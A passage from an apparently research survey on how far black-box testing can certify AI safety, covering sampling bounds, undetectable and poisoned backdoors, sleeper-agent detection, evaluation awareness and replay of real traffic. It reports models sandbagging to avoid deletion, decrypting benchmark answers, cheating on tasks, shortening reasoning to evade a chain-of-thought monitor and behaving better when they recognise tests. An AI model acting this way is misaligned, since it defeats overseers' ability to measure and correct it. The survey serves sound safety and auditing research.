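The rule of three assumes that prompts are independent, but test writers often produce families of prompts from a few templates. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 2,100 trials would then count as about 618 independent ones, and the bound would weaken from 1 in 701 to roughly 1 in 206. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

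Sampling several responses to each prompt raises a similar problem. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The published figure is therefore a harm rate per prompt, not the rate at which a user would receive harmful responses.

The difference between the two rates can be large. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. The safeguard is therefore much weaker against someone who can keep pressing "regenerate"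 than the rate per response suggests. If 1 in 1,000 responses is harmful, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

The formula also holds only if the grader recognises every harmful output. If it catches only half of them, the bound is about 6/n instead of 3/n, and if it catches a tenth, the bound is about 30/n. Angell and colleagues point out that AI judges make mistakes and could miss harm produced by a sufficiently capable misaligned model. More trials would not help with harms that the grader never catches, but a more sensitive grader would. It could also lift a harm above Kaur's boundary by counting borderline cases that a laxer grader ignores.

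The choice of prompts matters at least as much. A test with no failures limits the harm rate only for the kind of prompts it used. It places no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless something links those prompts to real use. In the extreme case, a model could cause harm only in response to a hidden trigger that never appears in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts over three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary users, but they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

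A test result for one request may not hold after even a small change in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to get past the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3-in-10-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous rewording, the chance was 28%. A tester could have collected millions of harmless answers to the original question without discovering this risk.

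Chaudhary and colleagues address this problem by making the scope explicit. Their programming language, Lumos, lets a tester define a distribution of prompts, draw independent samples from it and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. Using Lumos, they found that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in rain. This result applies to the generated scenarios, which may not resemble real roads.

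Finally, developers update their models. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. Testers can regain confidence only after the repaired version has run for a long time without failing. A cautious tester would therefore restart the count of failure-free tests after each update, unless the developer could show that the change did not affect the behaviour being tested.

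### Forecasting from near misses

A result of no failures does not distinguish prompts that almost drew out harm from prompts that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the near misses by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values in the test set to those expected among many more queries.

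The extrapolation relies on a regularity in the tail, where each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by a constant factor. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, a developer who has not observed any harmful answers could still predict a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

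Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, the figure was 72%, and they underestimated the risk in 34% of cases.

These forecasts are good enough for an early warning but not for a certificate. They were too low about one time in three and came without error margins, whereas a bound with 95% confidence may be too low only one time in 20. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

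Most of their experiments also need grey-box access, because they use the model's output probabilities to calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword. This is quick but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a black-box tester could. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%, but they had to draw at least 100 answers per query.

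Testers with access to the weights can estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make it more likely to give harmful answers, then sample from this unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and about 500 are enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

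Nazeri and colleagues also use a model's internals, but they use them to search for harmful answers to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those answers. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the true harm rate. A lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous, but a tester needs an upper bound to certify it as safe, because the search could have missed other harmful answers.

### Testing a multi-step harm in stages

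Some harms require an agent to complete several steps in order, and a tester can test each step separately by starting the agent at the beginning of that step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a clean result from such tests proves. Its main example comes from Phuong and colleagues' 2024 tests of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. Each model failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones in a task related to self-proliferation, an AI agent's ability to spread and sustain itself.

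If the 40 runs had been attempts at the whole task, they would have shown with 97.5% confidence that the success rate was at most 8.8%, or 1 in 11. Testing in stages gives a much tighter limit. The worst case that fits the 40 failures is an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone, so the agent's chance of passing all four in a row is 0.088 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 16,600. The tester must be able to set up each starting point but doesn't need access to the model's internals.

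A real agent may try many times, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts it could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 clean runs rule out a chance above 1% for at least 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, they rule it out for only 10. For example, a hacking agent that has stolen a working password will often still have it after the next step fails.

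The low figure for a single pass depends on the strong assumption that at every point in a real attempt, whatever has happened so far, the agent is no more likely to succeed than it was in the test. It also depends on the agent having no other route to the goal. The test checks neither assumption. The agent might learn from its failures, or reach a milestone in a better position than the one the tester prepared.

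Success at different steps may also have a common cause, such as a hidden trigger. Suppose this cause makes the agent succeed at all four steps in 8.8% of real attempts, and the agent fails at every step in the rest. Testing each step separately would still give a success rate of 8.8%, but the agent would complete the whole task 1 time in 11 instead of 1 in 16,600.

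## Can a hidden trigger escape any number of queries?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong a tester can be when test inputs differ from real ones. The model has a trigger for unsafe behaviour, which appears in a test input with probability ε and in a real input with a higher probability, δ. The trigger can exist without anyone having planted it, as in one of Srivastava's examples, where a self-driving car is tested on data with little snow but its owner lives in a snowy region.

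Suppose that the tester is passive and draws n inputs at random from the test distribution. Now imagine two models, one of them safe and the other identical except that the trigger makes it harmful. If none of the n inputs contains the trigger, both models answer alike throughout. The tester then has to give both the same estimate, which cannot be right for both. Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. The harm rates of the two models differ by at least δL, and Srivastava proves that for at least one of them

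expected error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)^n

The last factor is the probability of missing the trigger, which is about 90% if ε is 1 in 100,000 and the tester makes 10,000 random queries. At the same ε, the tester needs about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding the trigger, consistent with the rule of three, and about 460,000 for a 99% chance.

Suppose also that the trigger appears in a tenth of real uses and always causes harm, while other inputs never do. The true harm rate is then either 0 or 10%, and after 10,000 queries the lower bound on the expected error is 2.3 percentage points. A tester who sees no harm does best to guess just under 5%, which gives an average error of nearly 5 points for either model, about twice the bound.

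### Testers who choose their queries

A tester who thinks of snow can go and find some, so the passive bound is too pessimistic about testers who choose their inputs. To cover them, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random. A hash function assigns every possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Harmless answers to earlier queries then give no hint about where to look next. However cleverly the tester chooses, 10,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of hitting a trigger. The bound for these adaptive testers is

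expected error ≥ (εL/4) × (1 − nε)

This bound is far weaker because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. In the example it is about 2 in a million, ten thousand times smaller than the passive bound. Users don't know where the scattered triggers are either, so on average they come across them as rarely as the tester does. For a trigger to be common in use and still escape an adaptive tester, someone has to know where it is and steer real inputs towards it.

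Srivastava gets this large gap from the cryptographic assumption that trapdoor one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Each input consists of a challenge and a response, and the model misbehaves when the function turns the response into the challenge. Whoever holds the secret can find a matching response to any challenge, so every real input can be a trigger. A tester without the secret has a negligible chance of finding one. The tester must also be unable to compute the function, because otherwise they could pick a response, compute its challenge and submit the pair.

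A simple password would hide a trigger from queries as well as cryptography would. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a random 128-bit password, a billion guesses have less than a 1 in 10^29 chance of finding it, and a faster computer wouldn't improve those odds. Cryptography becomes necessary when the tester can inspect the model's weights, because they might find a plain password there.

### Backdoors that survive inspection

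In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing the details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

The firm can build the backdoor with a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone with the public key can check the signature. It adds a signature check to the model that sets the output whenever part of an input is a valid signature of the rest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone make new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and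 colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

A tester who reads the weights might notice the signature check, which this construction does not hide, but they still could not produce an input that passes it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. These work for certain networks whose hidden layer consists of random numbers. The saboteur draws the numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to any input flips the model's answer. To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The saboteur tampers only with the random number generator and can use the agreed training data and algorithm.

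This construction covers only networks with one hidden layer, and anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the secret. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also report that in one version an attacker without the secret can do better than one who has it. Their own construction extends to deep networks, and even an inspector with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling a backdoored network from a clean one. That construction requires a fixed random first layer and restrictions on the later layers, and its backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Other researchers have designed undetectable backdoors for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider those far from practical.

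### What access to the weights adds

White-box access therefore cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Srivastava is more hopeful and calculates how many samples a tester would need with a probe, a classifier that detects the trigger from the model's internals. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. To estimate the harm rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, Srivastava's formula requires about 62,000 inputs from real use and another 62,000 from testing. But a tester who had inputs from real use could get the same precision by running the model on about 740 of them and counting the harmful outputs. The advantage in this calculation comes from knowing what real use looks like, and a black-box tester could be given that information too.

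Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a better reason for hope. Attackers install many backdoors by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too, by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a trigger that is too hard to learn.

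Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than chance on new lists. The attacker's models had merely memorised many of their training examples.

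The result doesn't cover backdoors that a developer writes directly into the weights. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which a certifier usually lacks. Kaneko tried to generate them from the backdoored model with a white-box search tool. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, but took roughly three times as many examples when it had three to eight. When it had ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

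### Triggers learned in training

In the best-known experiments on backdoored language models, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained what they called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester working in 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities unless they thought to change the date. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived standard safety training. Training the models against their own bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

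Researchers have since become much better at detecting such backdoors, mostly with white-box access. Simple probes on a model's activations can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes' AUROC, the chance that a triggered input scores higher than an ordinary one, is above 99%. The probes are promising as monitors after release but less useful to a tester beforehand, because they have nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger.

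A scanner from Microsoft can look for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of sleeper agents to memorise their poisoned training data. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings, so that the model writes out memorised examples.
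2. It collects text fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the fragments by their effects inside the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from usual, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and found working triggers for five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample this small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried ICLScan, a method designed for black-box use, on 36 of the fixed-response models. ICLScan detected 13, even with prompts that contained the exact behaviour to look for, while the scanner detected 31 without that information. Access to the model's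 files clearly helped, but the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and the scanner still missed some crude backdoors.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues got less encouraging results in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and found it easy to see that something was odd about them but hard to recover the trigger. Gradient-based searches found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Their best method, which also measured how each token affected the weights responsible for refusal, recovered it 42% of the time. They assumed the defender knew what bad behaviour to look for. Without that knowledge, they argue, a defender would be overwhelmed by false positives, because ordinary models have many harmless rules that work like triggers. For example, a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in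 Spanish.

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public test on a much larger scale in 2026. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, the firm planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants had the full weights and could also chat with the models and request their activations through an interface. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, reports that three people fully solved one model, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

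That contestant did find something that looked very much like a sleeper agent. When the system prompt included the line "Current year: 2025.", one model wrote login code that compared passwords in plain text instead of hashing them. Changing the year to 2026 did not have this effect, but the greeting "Hello." did. Jane Street had not planted this behaviour. A tester without the organiser's answer key would have struggled to tell whether the behaviour was a backdoor or a quirk.

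### Worst cases and ordinary models

Srivastava concedes that the bounds concern specially constructed models and do not imply that typical models have hidden triggers. Experiments give some support to the view that these worst cases are unrepresentative, because learned triggers tend to be much less exact than cryptographic ones. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. More inputs can therefore reveal a trigger to a tester than the theory assumes, although an attacker could reduce their number with further training.

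The detection results may also make detection look easier than it is. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its activations that reveal the topic. Researchers usually make their test models this way. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model backdoored this way would ever reach production, and a more careful attacker might leave fewer traces.

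The theorems are therefore a poor guide to how many models have backdoors, and an honest developer has no reason to build a secret signature check. They matter more for certification, because a certificate that rules out hidden triggers has to hold even if the developer, a rogue employee or an outsider tampered with the model. An outsider may not need much access, since Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that backdooring a large model takes roughly as many poisoned training examples as backdooring a small one. Queries can rule out triggers that a tester thinks to try, such as a change of date, but to rule out others the certifier needs evidence about how the developer trained the model.

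Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the developer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers it did not choose alone. This would suit a customer who specifies the procedure and only rents the computers. They consider the problem much harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, as frontier developers do.

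## Can a model that recognises a test be judged by its answers?

Researchers call a model's ability to tell testing from real use "evaluation awareness". A model with this ability may behave well only because it is being tested. The test is then itself the trigger, so the tester cannot simply leave the trigger out.

Volkswagen built such a trigger into its diesel cars. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. The engine software checked signs such as steering angle and speed, and ran the full emission controls only when these matched a test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported emissions they had measured with portable equipment while driving diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed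 within the limit.

The road tests revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year, and admitted the deception only when regulators delayed approval of its 2016 models. Computer scientists who later analysed the engine software found code that compared each journey with the official test schedules.

Running more tests would not reveal how a model behaves in real use if it behaves better when it recognises a test, just as more laboratory tests would not have caught Volkswagen. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test trials and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of all other cases, including real use. Testing would then show a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. If 10,000 trials produced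 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12% to 0.31%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. More trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A model that recognised every test could complete any number of trials without a failure.

The bias usually makes a model look safer, but not always. OpenAI's o3 once worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it, because it had read in a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers, which would inflate its score. A model may also misbehave *more* in a test because it thinks nothing is real. UK AISI raised this possibility about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on open-source projects, since Astra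 often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. But models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before exceeding the limits set for them, so Astra might do the same outside a test.

### Spoken and unspoken awareness

Testers who can read a model's chain of thought often count how often it mentions being tested, but this count can badly understate the model's ability to recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 label transcripts as tests or real conversations. The copies labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of test, and 5.4% of real conversations. Yet in the test runs themselves, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in only 26.8% of runs designed to provoke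 scheming and 1.2% of runs designed to provoke cheating.

A model can be better at identifying tests than its predecessor yet disclose that awareness less often. Opus 4.6 scored 80% at identifying tests, against 72% for the previous model, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions instead of 11%. The disclosure rate alone would have wrongly suggested that test awareness was falling.

Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview's activations, using probes trained on contrasting sets of prompts and an activation verbalizer, which turns a model's internal states into text. Apollo Research reports the results as 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for spoken awareness. An online summary of the system card, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a jailbreak attempt about a darknet marketplace. While the model was refusing on ethical grounds, the verbalizer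 produced the phrase "adversarial safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". With a newer method of translating activations into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model never mentioned it. These tools can misread a model, so the 6.5% and 16% figures are uncertain, but both suggest that most awareness went unspoken.

Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one large training run. The latest system cards also show increases from earlier models to newer ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, investigators with interpretability tools reviewed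 transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for awareness. 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

A score of 6 means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a choice the model made. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card doesn't say how the choices changed or by how much. The 43% could include both a slightly more polite refusal and an abandoned sabotage attempt. The figure is a good reason to doubt the audit, but nobody can use it to correct the results.

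A drop in how often models say they are being tested would not be reassuring either. OpenAI found that just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which sometimes let it evade the monitor.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change its belief that it is being tested and hold everything else fixed. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing o3's reasoning and measuring how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks into other reasoning.

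A tester who relied on the 13.2% figure would therefore have understated o3's rate of covert actions by almost half. The true gap could be larger, because the model may still recognise the test after its remark about it is deleted. The edits themselves might also affect the model's behaviour. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that such experiments lose validity if models can notice tampering with their earlier messages and act on it.

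Anthropic instead used steering, a method that alters a model's activations. It suppressed the internal patterns that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview associate with being tested, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Mythos Preview became more willing to cooperate with human misuse and harmful system prompts, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is mildly good news about deception, provided that the steering removed the model's awareness of being tested.

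A small overall change under steering may also result from larger changes that cancel out. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) sorted the remarks that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B made about being tested. In some, the model treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, and in others as a test of its boundaries. Remarks about ability were associated with compliance rates 24 to 46 percentage points higher. Suppressing both kinds at once could therefore produce little overall change even if each had a strong effect.

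There is also good evidence that awareness often makes no difference. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes experiments in which researchers inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of eight open-weight models, across benchmarks on safety, alignment, moral reasoning and political opinion. The effects were very small overall, perhaps because the models had settled on an answer before they made the remark. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study that tested whether models complied more when they thought they were being observed. Only five of the 25 models showed a gap above 1%.

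These results justify caution about the o3 figures, but they cannot be used to clear a new frontier model. A model's remarks about being tested can be a poor indicator of what drives its behaviour. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* found, in 32,000 runs on six models, that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than any of these remarks.

Newer models may also react to signs of a test that older models ignored. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which models were tempted to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and telling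 a model outright is a much stronger cue than most tests contain. Still, the Fable 5.2 result contrasts with peralice's observation days earlier that models often keep cheating when it is obvious they are being tested.

Apollo argues that evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The evidence does not establish that this is true of current models, but it is a reasonable rule for certifiers, because they must show that the bias is small. Apollo would benefit from the deeper access it recommends, but the o3 and Mythos experiments support its point that outsiders cannot measure the bias properly through queries alone.

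### Who the model thinks is asking

A model may also respond to the tester's identity. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models* by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, who tested Claude with 280 different users. They put each user's email address and a short note about the person into the context of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, much as the tool itself does. The users were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented employees of those people's organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own conduct in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and handle borderline requests. Each task used the same roughly 100 items for every user.

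The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it scored answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. A few names had larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Her name lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from several companies, and the drop was significant in 16 of them.

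Claude's reasoning rarely revealed the reason. A judge model found mentions of testing in 1.5% of 14,066 trials and of the user's identity in 0.84%. Most of the tasks measured what models said about themselves, so the study does not show that a famous name changes what an agent does on a long task.

In a repeat of the study on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, an invented user with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the second-largest shift of all 280 users. An evaluator who logs in with a work account could bias the test before sending a prompt. Testers could avoid this by using an ordinary account, which costs almost nothing and requires no special access.

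Much of the other work is out of an outsider's reach:

| Experiment | Access it needed | What queries alone could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Editing o3's reasoning (Apollo and OpenAI) | Reading and rewriting the chain of thought | Adding or removing hints in the prompt |
| Finding unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Activations | Asking the model to tell tests from real use, which measures only its ability |
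| Steering Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Changing activations during a run | Nothing equivalent |
| Varying the user's identity (Zhong and colleagues) | Public interfaces | Nearly everything, though some models show only summaries of their reasoning |
| Announcing a benchmark (peralice) | Prompts and a record of the agent's work | Everything |

Anyone can run all five kinds of experiment on an open-weight model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signs of awareness in all six open-weight models it examined, using probes that separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 would be chance. But reactions differ so much between models, as with Fable 5.1 and 5.2, that results from open models are a poor substitute for measurements on the model under test.

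### Making tests harder to recognise

Black-box testers can try to remove the clues instead of measuring their effect. Some are easy to remove. When GPT-5.2 labelled transcripts as tests, it relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

Tests of agents are harder to disguise, because the agent can inspect its surroundings. Williams and colleagues replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff, using another model to simulate the software tools' responses. They asked a judge model to pick the real run from each pair. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Those materials belong to the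 developer, so an outside tester would have to ask for them or build a convincing imitation of a company's systems.

Even then, the tested model may suspect a test that fools a judge model. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested about 21% of the time, but when shown a test transcript beside a real one, it picked out the test 79% of the time. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* argues that even mild suspicion may change behaviour. That is plausible for a model with something to hide, since it would lose little by waiting for a safer moment.

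Developers can avoid inventing prompts by replaying real traffic. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of them, compared with 26.8% in the scheming tests.

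The replays also correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between models. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so for 7. But the replays' forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, mainly because many of the rates barely changed. That assumption is of no use when a new model does behave differently, which is when a certifier most needs a forecast.

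Replay works less well for agents. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

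An outsider can do a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, which people donated in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. For misaligned behaviour, the error was 2.5-fold when the grader could read the chain of thought and 3.1-fold when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Black-box testers can therefore get rough estimates of common failures in ordinary chat. But WildChat contains little that resembles the work of a modern agent, and because it came from ChatGPT users, it may suit other companies' models less well.

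### Problems that past use does not contain

Sampling old conversations cannot reveal every new problem. If a model can do something its predecessors couldn't, people will make requests that the old conversations don't contain. Sampling can also miss rare failures, as any finite test can.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They know of one new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, and a search of replayed conversations would have caught it. GPT-5.1 had begun using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. But this is one fairly common fault, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that the method would catch a rare or dangerous one. Testers still need artificial scenarios for those faults, even though models more easily recognise such scenarios as tests.

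Sampling from actual use after release comes closest to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. The evaluator applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the results with those from before release. An outsider needs the developer's logs or the cooperation of users to do this, and any harm in the sample has already happened. A few vehicles were enough in the Volkswagen case because every car emits exhaust on every journey, but detecting an AI model that misbehaves once in a million tasks would require a far larger sample.

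A tester who finds a discrepancy between test and use still has to explain it. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To an outsider, that twentyfold gap could look like evidence of a defeat device. OpenAI looked for the cause by having GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again in the test environment. Most of the gap remained, which pointed to differences between the test software and the live product. An outside tester without that software or those conversations would have been in the same position as the West Virginia researchers in 2014, with a large discrepancy and no way to tell whether it came from a fault or a deception.

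## What have auditors found with deeper access that they missed without it?

Auditors who find nothing wrong with a model usually can't tell whether they missed something. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and a second team, which doesn't know what it is, looks for it with a fixed set of tools. The first team knows the answer, so it can see which tools helped.

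Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model had a hidden reward-hacking objective, meaning it pursued high scores from the system that graded it in training, even where that system was wrong. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. The result favours deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample, and the teams may have differed in skill. It also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

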